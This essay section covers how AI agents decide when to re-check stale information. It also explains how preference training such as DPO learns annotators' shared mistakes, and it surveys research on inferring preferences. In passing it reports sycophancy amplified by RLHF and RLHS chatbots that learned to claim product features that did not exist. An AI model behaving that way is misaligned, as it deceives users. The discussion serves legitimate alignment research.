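An agent with a reliable timestamp doesn't need to allow for a noisy internal clock, so it has no reason to match human estimates of elapsed time. It also shouldn't match people's beliefs about how often information changes once it has a good record of past changes or an expiry time from the source. Before that, people's beliefs may be the best evidence available. Most adults have a fair idea that hotel prices change more often than refund policies, and a new agent would do well to start from that belief. It would be a mistake to keep relying on it after a hundred lookups have shown how often a particular hotel changes its prices and policies.

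Matching also fails when other people bear the cost. Suppose a lookup costs 10 cents and a wrong price would cause the user 20 cents' worth of embarrassment, so c/L is 0.5 and the threshold is 16.6 hours. But the user is about to send the figure to eight colleagues, each of whom would lose 10 cents by relying on a wrong one. The total harm is then a dollar, so c/L is 0.1 and the assistant should look again at noon. The user's preference leaves out the colleagues' losses, even though the user has made no factual error.

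Those losses would count under Harsanyi's theory, since he thought a moral judgement gives everyone's interests equal weight, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make respect for other people part of being a good assistant. Other people's losses can also be a reason against a lookup. A user who wants the price refreshed every few seconds may lose nothing by it while slowing down the hotel's website for other guests, so the true *c* is higher than the user's own.

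An agent should be careful about overriding a user for the sake of others, because it often can't tell who will rely on an answer. When it can tell, and a lookup takes little time or money, doing the lookup is an easy way to protect them. If the lookup would take a lot of either, the agent can at least include the time of the price in the message the colleagues will read.

### Saying how old the information is

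An agent can often correct a user's sense of time by stating the age of the information. If it writes "$360, at the 9:00 price", the user can see that three hours have passed and decide what to do next. This fits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' idea of a good assistant, which helps people make an informed choice without making it for them.

The age alone doesn't tell the user how likely it is that the price has changed, so someone who underestimates the change rate may decline a lookup they would want if they knew the true rate. The assistant could add that the hotel changes its price about once a day, or that about 12 in 100 prices of this age are out of date. The second is probably better, because people tend to underuse change rates even when they can see them.

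The assistant's wording also matters. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) discusses earlier work on predictive algorithms in which persuasive explanations led people to rely on a system too much or trust it too little. That work recommends explanations that inform instead of persuade. "Prices may rise at any moment" is true of almost every hotel and would mostly push the user towards a lookup or a booking. Giving the chance as "12 in 100" lets the user weigh the risk.

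Reading and answering an offer to look again probably takes longer than a three-second lookup, and users who see a warning under every answer may stop reading the warnings. If a lookup is quick and cheap and the threshold has passed, the assistant should look and report the result, for example that two nights now cost $390 because the rate has risen to $195 since 9:00. It makes more sense to say how old the information is and offer a lookup when looking is slow or expensive, or when the assistant can't tell how much the user cares. A user with firm views could also give a standing instruction, such as "always check before quoting a price".

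A stated age can do harm if it counts from the wrong moment. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) warned pilots about this after two fatal accidents. Cockpit displays can show a weather map that a service provider assembles from many ground radars, with a label giving the map's age. As ATC Network's *NTSB issues safety alert to pilots on limitations of in-cockpit weather radar* explains, the label counts from when the provider created the map, not from when the radars observed the weather. In both accidents, the label would have read one minute while the weather was as much as five to eight minutes old.

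Plane & Pilot's *When Using NEXRAD Can Be Dangerous* puts the largest gap in one of the accidents at 8 minutes and 22 seconds. A storm moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels more than 8 kilometres in that time, but only one kilometre in the minute that the label suggested. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the delay built up while the radars scanned the sky and sent in their data, and while the provider assembled the next map. The display unit's manual said that the images were not in real time and were only for long-range planning, but a pilot in bad weather is looking at the label rather than the manual.

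An agent can repeat this mistake if it measures a price's age from its own lookup. Suppose the booking site was showing an hour-old price at 9:00. At noon the price is four hours old, and the chance that it is wrong is 15.4%, not 11.8%. This barely affects when the assistant should look again. If the site always runs an hour behind, a new lookup will also return an hour-old price, so the threshold for looking again rises only from 2.53 to 2.64 hours. But the user should trust the answer less, because even straight after a lookup there is a 4% chance that the price is wrong, which a label reading "checked just now" hides.

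The pilots were in a similar position, since they could not get a newer map and needed to know how far to trust the one they had. An agent should therefore report when the source last confirmed the information, if the source gives a time. If it doesn't, the agent should say "I looked this up at 9:00", which is true, rather than "this was the price at 9:00", which may not be.

### What to match and what to correct

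For the hotel at noon, a user with c/L = 0.1 should get a new lookup, even if the morning felt short to them. A user with c/L = 0.15 should get the answer "$360, at the price I looked up at 9:00", because they would still rather not wait if they knew the facts. The table shows how the assistant should treat each part of the judgement.

| Part of the judgement | Target | In the hotel example | Exception |
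|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the lookup | Correct | Use 3 hours, not the 2 that it felt like | Without timestamps, estimate from typical gaps |
| Change rate | Correct | Use one change every 24 hours, from the hotel's record, not the user's guess of 36 | The user knows something specific, such as a promise to hold the rate, or there is no record yet |
| Chance that the price has changed | Correct | Calculate 11.8% from the time and the rate | The hotel changes its prices on a schedule |
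| Harm from a wrong price | Match | Use the user's own stakes, and update them when the user is about to book | Other people will rely on the price |
| Dislike of waiting | Match | Wait until 3.9 hours for the user with c/L = 0.15 | The user is wrong about how long a lookup takes, or frequent lookups burden others |
| How long the lookup feels | Match | Show the real steps of the lookup while it runs | Never invent steps or delays |
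| Words about time | Match | Take "just now" to mean the 9:00 lookup | Use clock times in the assistant's own statements |
| What users expect the agent to do | Match where it is cheap | Look again after a round two hours | Announce a change that could produce new stale answers |

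## What preference-based training does with the errors

A developer may want an agent to correct people's factual errors and match their preferences, but the usual training data record only which response people chose. Suppose the annotators of the hotel conversation all believe that the hotel changes its price every 36 hours, when it actually does so every 24. Most of them then wrongly prefer the answer "$360" to a new lookup at noon. An agent trained on these labels will also answer from memory, probably more consistently than the annotators would.

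### From choices to rewards

Most preference-based training relies on the Bradley–Terry model. In this model every response has a hidden score, its reward *R*, and the chance that a person chooses one response over another depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = σ(R₁ − R₂)

If the rewards are equal, people choose each response half the time. If the better response's reward is higher by 1, they choose it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95%. The model allows only for random mistakes, which become rarer as the difference grows. It can't represent a mistake that makes most people choose the worse response.

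In the hotel example, suppose a saving of two cents corresponds to a reward difference of 1. For annotators who know the true change rate, a lookup at noon costs 10 cents and avoids an expected loss of 11.8 cents, so it is better by 1.8 cents and about 71% of them choose it. Annotators who believe in the 36-hour interval put the expected loss at only 8.0 cents, so they see answering directly as better by 2.0 cents, and 73% choose it. The model fitted to their labels learns a reward difference of 1.0 in favour of the direct answer. Increasing the number of labels from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of this estimate from 0.23 to 0.02 but does not correct the annotators' mistake.

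Direct preference optimization (DPO) inherits this assumption. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the older two-step method, in which a developer first fits a reward model to people's choices, then trains the agent to earn a high reward without moving too far from a frozen copy of itself. The best possible agent under this trade-off has a known form:

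new probability = frozen copy's probability × exp(R/β) / Z

Here β controls how far the agent's new probabilities may move from the old ones, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives R = βr + β ln Z, where *r* is the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. Both responses follow the same conversation, so they share Z, which cancels when we subtract one reward from the other, leaving R₁ − R₂ = β(r₁ − r₂). Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss, −log σ(β(r₁ − r₂)). The developer no longer needs a separate reward model, but the agent still learns from people's choices as if their only mistakes were random.

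The same formula shows why the agent can be more consistent than the annotators. With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 1.0 multiplies the odds of a direct answer by exp(10), or about 22,000. An agent that began at even odds would end up answering directly more than 99.99% of the time, although only 73% of the annotators' choices favoured it. Real training may stop well before this point. This consistency helps when the majority is right, because the agent drops people's random slips, but when the majority is wrong, the agent also drops the 27% of cases in which people would have looked again.

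Rafailov and colleagues note that a model should not imitate everything people do. It should know about a misconception that half of people hold, for example, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Training on human preferences is meant to select the good behaviour. This works when people can recognise a good response, but an annotator with a false belief about hotel prices prefers the response that fits the belief.

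### Random mistakes and shared ones

Developers usually deal with unreliable annotators by collecting several labels for each sample. Suppose five annotators each err with probability 0.3, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if three, four or all five of them err, which has probability 0.132 + 0.028 + 0.002, or about 16%. But if most people share a false belief, so that each annotator errs with probability 0.7, the same vote makes things worse:

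| Annotators | Majority wrong if each errs 30% of the time | Majority wrong if each errs 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 5 | 16% | 84% |
| 25 | 2% | 98% |

Keeping only the samples on which all five annotators agree has an even stronger effect. If each annotator errs 30% of the time, only 1.4% of the unanimous labels are wrong, but if each errs 70% of the time, 98.6% are wrong. The filter that Cheng and colleagues applied to TicToc is nearly this strict, since one firm vote against the other four is enough to exclude a sample.

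The annotators in these examples don't copy or even meet each other. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out, conditions that push many annotators the same way can bias the learned reward even if each of them works independently. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the two-step method described above.)

*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates both kinds of error. The true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features of a response. To imitate a careless annotator, the researchers add a new random number to each comparison. To imitate a biased teacher, they tilt the weights in a random direction that stays fixed for the whole trial. The random numbers average out over many comparisons, but the tilt affects every label, so a learner with unlimited data from the biased teacher would recover the tilted weights.

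Another simulation suggests that a pull towards the middle may be especially harmful. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) trained small models to combine scores from several AI judges to predict simulated human ratings of answers, then tested the effect of corrupting some of the training ratings. With random errors of up to about three points added to 30% of the ratings, the models still explained over half of the variation. Shifting ratings consistently up or down by as much as two points did more damage, and squeezing them from a range of 0–10 into 2–8 did the most. With half the ratings corrupted in either of these two ways, the models explained less than 40% of the variation. People squeeze change rates in roughly the same way when they treat a twentyfold difference as threefold, though the simulation only tested ratings of answers.

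More sophisticated models of annotators do not necessarily help. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, notes that the basic model assumes all annotators form preferences in the same underlying way. One extension rates each annotator's reliability by how closely their choices follow the shared reward. This helps find people who click at random. But the shared reward is learned from the same choices, so if most annotators think that hotel prices stay current for 36 hours, the few who know better will look unreliable. Other extensions learn a separate reward for each person or group, and these would treat the false belief as a preference.

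A developer cannot find an error that annotators share simply by checking whether the labels lean one way overall. People who underreact to differences in how quickly facts change ask for too many lookups of stable facts and too few of volatile ones, so the total could be about right while the individual decisions are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a similar problem with annotators who prefer answers that agree with the user. This bias favours whichever side the user takes, so a dataset with equal numbers of users on each side still teaches the model that agreeing is good.

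The learned error can also be larger than the human one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the preferences of people and reward models on pairs of answers altered to contain a particular superficial feature. It warns that when a model prefers the feature much more strongly than people do, training may have magnified a slight pattern in the data.

All this assumes that an annotator has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often have none and make up an answer. In two datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100. Harm is a harder subject than hotel prices, and most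 people probably do have a view on whether a three-day-old room rate is good enough. They are less likely to have one about a three-hour-old rate, so a label there could be little more than a reaction to the wording of the question.

### The training experiment on TicToc

Cheng and colleagues trained five models on their staleness labels with a version of DPO. They divided TicToc by scenario, so that no model saw the same kind of task in training and in the test:

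| | Low sensitivity | Medium sensitivity | High sensitivity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training scenarios | 21 | 19 | 10 | 50 |
| Test scenarios | 8 | 6 | 12 | 26 |

About 65% of the samples were used for training. The models were two versions of Llama, two of Qwen3, and Ministral-8B, all small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each was trained on this data once, with β set to 0.05 or 0.1.

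Cheng and colleagues call the resulting gains "massive", but they give the figures only in a chart. The division by scenario makes the result more impressive, because a model that had only memorised what people want from a flight search would have had no advantage on hotel rooms, which were in the test set. In their published abstract, they describe the result more modestly, as evidence that this kind of training can be a viable way to align tool use with people's sense of time.

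Their version of DPO takes account of how firmly the annotators agreed. If S is the average answer for a sample, from 0 (answer directly) to 3 (call the tool), the loss is

−log σ(β(r₁ − r₂) − δ), where δ = |S − 1.5|

The loss becomes small only when the model favours the preferred response by more than the margin δ. This margin is larger for samples on which all the annotators agree than for those on which they split. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) uses a similar idea. It points out that the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that people prefer a response but not how much better they think it is.

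At a given point in training, a sample pushes the model with a strength proportional to σ(δ − gap), where the gap is β(r₁ − r₂). The table shows this strength for three possible sets of answers from five annotators.

| Answers | S | δ | Push at the start | Push once the gap is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five "answer directly" | 0 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Three "call the tool", two "answer directly" | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
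| Two "call the tool", one leaning towards it, two "answer directly" | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.20 |

The formula does not quite support Cheng and colleagues' claim that near-ties contribute very little to training. At the start, a near-tie pushes the model almost two-thirds as hard as a unanimous sample, and the ratio approaches one to four only later. Even when δ = 0, the loss does not vanish, because it becomes ordinary DPO. To make near-ties count for little from the beginning, the developer would have to multiply the loss by δ instead of subtracting δ inside it. Among the samples that passed the filter for agreement, δ ranges only from 1.0 to 1.5, so they all push the model about equally hard at the start.

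The margin makes sense if annotators make only random mistakes. If each of five annotators is wrong 30% of the time, a unanimous label is wrong in 1.4% of cases and a three-to-two majority in 30%, so the unanimous label deserves more weight. But the margin can't distinguish agreement on the truth from agreement on a mistake. If all five think that hotel prices last 36 hours and answer directly at noon, their wrong label gets the maximum margin of 1.5. If they all know the true rate but differ in how much they mind a lookup, the sample gets a margin of perhaps 0.3. Training therefore reinforces shared errors of fact more strongly than labels on which preferences really differ, which is the opposite of what a developer who wanted to correct those errors would choose.

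The test cannot show whether the model has learned the annotators' errors, because the test and training labels came from the same pool of annotators, under the same instructions, and went through the same filters. Suppose annotators underestimate how often all travel prices change. A model could learn this error from the flight and rental car scenarios in its training data, apply it to hotel rooms, and score higher on the test as a result. Splitting the data by scenario shows that what the model learned carries over to new subjects, but what it learned can include the annotators' errors.

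A higher score might not mean that a model has learned how fast different things change. Every short gap in TicToc lasts at most six minutes, and every long gap lasts at least an hour. A model that ignored the subject and applied a single cutoff, such as half an hour, would answer directly after every short gap and call the tool after every long one. Most annotators probably did the same in most scenarios. The model's errors would show up at the middle gaps, where it would call the tool for three-day-old degree requirements and reuse a three-minute-old stock order, but the filter probably removed many of those samples. Comparing the trained models with a fixed cutoff would show how much more they had learned.

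Still, the training probably improved the models' decisions overall, because most of the remaining labels were for gaps well away from the re-check threshold, where people's errors rarely lead to a wrong label. A small model that had been calling tools almost at random would gain far more from those labels than it lost from a few wrong ones. The wrong labels probably do the most harm in cases such as the hotel at noon.

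### Three explanations of one choice

If a developer suspects that a label is distorted, the label itself does not show which part of the judgement to correct. Take someone who reuses the hotel price for up to two hours and looks it up again after that. With accurate beliefs and c/L = 0.10, they would wait 2.53 hours. Any of three differences would account for the earlier lookup:

| Possible explanation | Kind of difference | When the agent should look again for this person |
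|---|---|---|
| Two hours feel like 2.53 | Error about elapsed time | After 2.53 hours |
| They believe the price changes every 19 hours, not every 24 | Error about the change rate | After 2.53 hours |
| Their c/L is 0.08, not 0.10 | Preference | After 2 hours |

A combination of errors could also produce this behaviour. Someone who feels two hours as only 80 minutes, but believes that the price changes every 12.7 hours, would also look after two hours because the two large errors cancel out. Collecting more of this person's choices about the same hotel would establish the two-hour threshold very precisely, but would not help us tell which explanation is right.

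For this one hotel, a wrong guess costs only about two cents. But developers train agents to handle new cases, where the explanations imply different behaviour. Suppose the same person asks about a restaurant menu that changes once a week on average, and a lookup and a stale answer each cost what they did before. The agent should check the menu again after 17.7 hours if the person was only mistaken about hotels, but after 14.0 hours if their c/L really is 0.08.

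The guess matters more when the error is larger. With a true c/L of 0.10, someone who misjudged change rates as badly as the participants in Glaze and colleagues' dot-watching experiment would re-check a stable fact at an expected cost of 2.8 cents and a volatile one at 17 cents. A developer who assumed the person's rates were right would infer a c/L of 0.028 for the stable fact and 0.17 for the volatile one. The agent would then treat this person as very anxious about stable facts and relaxed about volatile ones, when they care equally about both.

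### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general version of this problem. It describes a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's knowledge, skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

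Their first result is easy to prove. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, namely one that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. The observer therefore can't rule out any reward function, even knowing exactly what the person would do in every situation. Whatever an agent does on the person's behalf, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour.

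Scientists often face many theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that simplicity does not help here. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as simple as any that fit. For the person who looks up the hotel price after two hours, they would be:

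- The person wants exactly what they do, so looking after two hours is perfect by their own standards.
- The person wants nothing at all and looks after two hours out of blind habit.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do and gets it wrong every time.

The sensible explanation is that the person wants accurate prices without too much waiting and has a slightly faulty sense of time. This explanation is probably more complicated, because it has to specify the faults. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that it is more complicated, but do not prove it. They do show that for any sensible explanation there is an equally simple one in which the person wants the opposite and acts against that desire.

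Nobody would take the second or third explanation seriously, but the first is more troublesome because preference-based training relies on nearly the same assumption. DPO treats whatever people choose as what they want, apart from random errors.

People work out what others want and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that we must share assumptions about what people typically want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions because observation alone cannot supply them, and compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

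For staleness, much of the gap is easy to fill. We can assume that people dislike both stale answers and pointless waiting, and that they roughly follow the re-check rule with mistaken inputs. These assumptions rule out the absurd explanations. The remaining problem is an ordinary shortage of data, with three unknown quantities and one observed threshold, and a developer can measure the true values of two of the unknowns.

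### What assumptions and extra data can achieve

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) show in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* how a program can infer a person's preferences, false beliefs and biases together. They model how a person with given preferences, beliefs and degree of short-sightedness would behave, then use Bayesian inference to find the combinations that best explain what the person did. In one example, a simulated person passes up two nearby restaurants and takes a longer route to a vegetarian cafe. The person may be avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop on the shorter route, or may have been heading for a noodle shop on the stale belief that it was still open.

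In another example, a person eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the vegetarian cafe once. A model that allows only for random mistakes infers that they prefer doughnuts. The model that allows for temptation gives a 59% chance that they prefer the cafe, which is only weak support for that explanation. Evans and colleagues accept that a few actions often do not identify a single set of preferences. In such cases their program gives a range of explanations with a probability for each. People who were asked to explain the same walks gave similar explanations, so the program's assumptions seem fairly close to those we make about each other.

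Evans and colleagues had to specify the possible biases in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn them from data. In their opening example, a graduate student expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month ahead and still misses the deadline. An observer who allows only for random mistakes can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

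To get round the impossibility result, Shah and colleagues assume that a person has the same biases in similar tasks. They also assume either that the observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person is close to rational. They tested both approaches on 12 kinds of simulated people, who moved around a grid to collect rewards. Some were rational, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or inconsistent over time. Half of the 12 kinds also made random mistakes. The table shows the average reward an agent then earned on their behalf, as a share of the maximum possible.

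| What the observer assumed | Result |
|---|---|
| People make no mistakes | 67% |
| People make only random mistakes | 80% |
| Biases are unknown, but the observer knows what people wanted in most tasks | 90% |
| Biases are unknown, but people are close to rational | 85–86% |
| Biases are unknown, with no starting assumption of rationality | −4% to 3% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. With nothing to anchor it, the program learned to predict behaviour quite well but learned almost nothing about what people wanted. The second row is the closest to DPO because, for a choice between two options, it assumes the same kind of random mistake as the Bradley–Terry model. Assuming this kind of mistake did much better than nothing, but learning the biases did better still.

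Shah and colleagues describe their findings as mixed. The neural network that learned the biases could only approximate a person's planning. For perfectly rational people, an exact model of planning achieved 98.1%, while the two learning methods achieved about 87% and 86%. Shah and colleagues suggest combining learned biases with what psychologists know about people. That seems promising for staleness, where the rule is a one-line formula, so no neural network is needed to approximate it.

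In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured what happens when the observer assumes the wrong bias, also using simulated people, in small random environments, a grid and a driving task. Treating a biased person as someone who makes only random mistakes could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and relying on a prior guess about what people want. In many cases, though, knowing the kind of bias but not its strength was enough to do much better than assuming random mistakes. For staleness, this would mean that a developer who knew that people underreact to differences in change rate, but not by how much, could still improve on taking their choices at face value.

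Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a rational one, if the observer understands the bias. In the driving task, far-sighted drivers merged in much the same way however much they cared about speed, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about that preference. Short-sighted drivers swung out to overtake only if they cared a lot about speed. Something similar could happen with a three-day-old hotel price. There is a 95% chance that it has changed, so almost any well-informed person would look again, whatever their c/L. Someone who wrongly thought the price changed every 28 days would put the chance at about 10%, so their decision would show whether their c/L was above or below 0.10. An observer unaware of the mistake would draw a very wrong conclusion from the same decision.

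These studies used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's true reward function to check the answer. Staleness is easier in one respect, since a developer can check people's beliefs about how quickly information changes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes two earlier methods that suit this case well. Gong and Zhang (2020) infer a person's reward function together with their possibly false beliefs about how the world changes, and Marklund and Van Roy (2024) also try to separate people's goals from such beliefs. Applied to staleness labels, a method of this kind would estimate how often each annotator thinks hotel prices change and how much they mind a lookup. The developer could then compare the estimated belief with the hotel's own record.

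## How training could separate facts from preferences

A developer who has a hotel's price record can use it, instead of people's choices, to work out how often the price changes. The developer can then ask people only how much they mind waiting and how much a wrong price would hurt them, since the record doesn't show either. The table compares this approach with three others that also try to keep people's preferences and replace their mistaken beliefs.

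| Approach | What people supply | What records supply | Tested on staleness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only about costs | How much they mind a wait and a wrong answer | Change rates | Untested as a way to train agents |
| Hindsight feedback | A judgement made after learning what happened | Whether the information had changed | Untested |
| Model the annotator's error | Staleness labels and some stated beliefs | True change rates | Untested |
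| Reward from recorded changes | Costs, which set the penalties | Whether each answer was current | Only in part |

### Asking only about costs

Most people can say how long they would wait to avoid a wrong price, even if they know nothing about hotels. If a user would wait up to 30 seconds to avoid a price that was certain to be wrong, and a lookup takes 3 seconds, then c/L = 3/30 = 0.1. The agent gets the elapsed time from its timestamps and the change rate from the hotel's record, then applies the re-check rule.

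An example with three hotels, whose prices change at different rates, shows how this differs from training on raw labels. Users ask for the total cost at each hotel 1, 3 and 12 hours after the assistant looked up the price, making nine queries. The annotators all have c/L = 0.1, but they underestimate how much these rates differ.

| Price really changes every | Annotators believe | Threshold from their labels | Threshold from costs and records | Query decided differently |
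|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 12 hours | 1.3 hours | 38 minutes | 1 hour: labels favour answering, records favour looking |
| 24 hours | 36 hours | 3.8 hours | 2.5 hours | 3 hours: labels favour answering, records favour looking |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 8.9 hours | 17.7 hours | 12 hours: labels favour looking, records favour answering |

If a lookup costs 10 cents and a stale answer costs a dollar, an agent that copied the labels perfectly would make four lookups, at an expected total cost of 74 cents. An agent that used costs and records would make five lookups, at an expected total of 63 cents.

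This depends on people describing their costs fairly accurately. If the annotators said 60 seconds when the true figure was 30, the total would be 66 cents, and if they said 15 seconds, it would be 70 cents. Both totals are still better than the result of copying the labels. But if they said 7.5 seconds, the agent would reuse prices for far too long and the total would rise to $1.29. People may well misjudge a wait they only imagine, so a developer should compare their answers with how long users actually wait before giving up.

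The best evidence for this approach comes from a related problem. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) estimated the relevant probabilities separately and gave them to the agent along with the penalty for checking. In its simplest task, one of three boxes holds a prize. The agent can open a box to check it, which shrinks the prize by a known factor, or commit to a guess. Qwen3-8B made the best possible choices in 94% of games when it knew each box's probability and in 23% when it didn't. That comparison overstates the method's benefit, since nobody can play this game well without the probabilities. More usefully, the same model did so in only 20% of games when it had the probabilities but could not reason before acting, so it needed both.

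Their second task is closer to re-checking. The agent could answer a factual question from memory or search first, in which case its reward for a right answer was multiplied by a factor γ. If a search always gave the right answer, the agent should search whenever the chance that its memory is wrong exceeds 1 − γ, so 1 − γ plays the part of c/L. Over 1,000 questions, the average rewards were:

| Strategy | Share of questions searched | Average reward |
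|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 0.213 |
| Model decides from the question and the cost | 61% | 0.283 |
| Model also gets its estimated chance of being right | 65% | 0.293 |

The last step adds little. The penalty for searching was also very high here, with 1 − γ between 0.35 and 0.9, whereas c/L is about 0.1 for the hotel. More encouragingly, Ding and colleagues reduced the average error in the model's stated confidence from 0.62 to 0.03 by checking it against the model's past results. Replacing a believed change rate with a recorded one is the same kind of correction.

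Supplying the probability also spares the model a step that it tends to skip. Cheng and colleagues searched the reasoning of six Qwen3 models on TicToc and found that it mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases, although every message carried one. Even when a model reasons well, it may not act on its reasoning. The 1.7-billion-parameter version often concluded that it should answer directly and then called the tool anyway, a pattern that accounted for 61% of its unnecessary calls. The software around the model could instead apply the re-check rule and give the model the resulting instruction.

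Wu and colleagues did something like this in *ERRAND*, where a scheduler outside the model decides which facts to re-check. The scheduler weighs the chance that a fact has changed, the loss from relying on it and the number of steps a check takes. With the same limit on checks, it beat eager re-checking by 10.0 percentage points. The lead was 2.3 points on steps that the agent's notes covered fully and 12.9 where coverage was thinnest. This is direct evidence that weighing these factors helps with stale information, but the researchers set the losses themselves and did no training, so it does not show that losses stated by users would work.

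Users also can't report every drawback of a lookup. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), making an agent refresh its view of a task raised its success rate by about 13 percentage points when the view was out of date, but lowered it by about 9 when the view was current. A needless lookup can evidently disrupt an agent's work as well as delay the user. Users who are asked about waiting wouldn't think of this disruption, so the developer has to measure it and add it to *c*.

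A developer should count the user's wait only once when a single lookup serves several purposes. Wang and colleagues' work on when a memory is safe to act on allows for checks that cover several facts at once. For example, one query to the booking site might refresh the price, the number of rooms left and the refund terms. If the developer weighed the full wait against each fact separately, the lookup could seem not worth making for any of them, even when it is well worth making for all three together.

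The records can fail too. The simple estimate in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* assigns a change rate of zero to a fact that has never changed. However carefully the developer asks about costs, the agent still has to use the rate of similar facts instead.

### Showing annotators what happened

A developer could tell annotators how the assistant's decision turned out and then have them judge the whole decision, instead of asking them about costs. For example, suppose the assistant quotes a hotel price of $360 at noon without rechecking it. The annotator learns that the price had gone up at eleven, and only then says whether the assistant should have checked. Annotators would no longer need to guess how often hotels change their prices.

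Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *RLHS* as reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They trained chatbots to advise customers who had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could not see the features of the three products available. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

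A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the judge. For immediate feedback, it compared two chats as soon as they ended. For hindsight feedback, it was first told whether the purchase met the requirement. Each task had 11,000 comparisons, 10,000 of them for training. After Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction was almost perfect, but their average score was −0.71. The model had learned to claim features that the products lacked. With hindsight feedback, the average score was +0.18.

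Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways, this time built on Llama-3-8B:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most relevant to staleness labels. People who had only seen the chat rated the two chatbots about equally, so their ratings did not reveal that one was misleading customers. TicToc's annotators also judged before any outcome was known.

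But in these experiments, hindsight removed an error that the chatbot caused by making false claims. Annotators who think hotel prices last 36 hours believe that regardless of what the assistant says. Hindsight should help with that error too, since it replaces the guess with a fact, but we can't use the size of the improvement in the shopping study to predict how much.

Chance also matters far more in decisions about staleness than in advice about televisions. A television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, so a bad purchase usually meant the advice was bad. An assistant that reuses a three-minute-old hotel price has made a good decision even if the price has just changed, but an annotator who has seen the new price may find this hard to accept.

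Suppose annotators judge only by the outcome, preferring a lookup if the price had changed and a direct answer if it hadn't. At noon the price has changed in 11.8% of cases, so about 88% of the labels are for answering directly. A model that follows the majority will look up the price again only once a change is more likely than not, which happens after 24 × ln 2 = 16.6 hours. The correct wait is 2.53 hours, so this is a larger error than that of annotators who don't know the outcome and hold the wrong belief, who would wait 3.8 hours.

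The labels go wrong because they count a needless lookup and a stale answer as equally bad. If annotators instead said how much better one response was, luck would average out. When the price has changed, looking again is better by 90 cents, and when it hasn't, it is worse by 10. The average at noon is

0.118 × 90 − 0.882 × 10 = 1.8 cents in favour of looking

which is what the re-check rule gives. Hindsight feedback for staleness therefore needs graded judgements, and a developer who converts them into plain choices before training brings the problem back.

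Developers could also guard against lucky guesses by rewarding a way of acting only if it works repeatedly. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025), which trained models partly to know when to search, first identified sequences of actions that reliably earned good rewards, then chose individual examples to train on. This kept lucky guesses out of the training data. For hotels, a developer could group all the cases with a three-hour gap and judge "answer directly" by its average result.

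*RLHS* used simulated outcomes, which are quicker to get than real ones. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate as long as the chatbot's answers can't influence it, and a much weaker simulator still produced an average score of +0.12. For staleness, though, the outcomes have to come from records, because a simulator could repeat the human error. If it had learned from human text that hotels change their prices every 36 hours, it would show annotators too few changes, and the error would be back in the labels.

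### Modelling the annotator's error

A developer who already has thousands of labels and can't question the annotators again has a third option, which is to estimate how the annotators' beliefs are distorted and correct for it. Suppose annotators start to prefer a lookup when a price is 3.8 hours old, and a separate survey finds that people like them think such prices last 36 hours. Then c/L = 1 − exp(−3.8/36) = 0.10. The agent keeps this ratio, replaces 36 hours with the recorded 24, and looks again after 2.53 hours.

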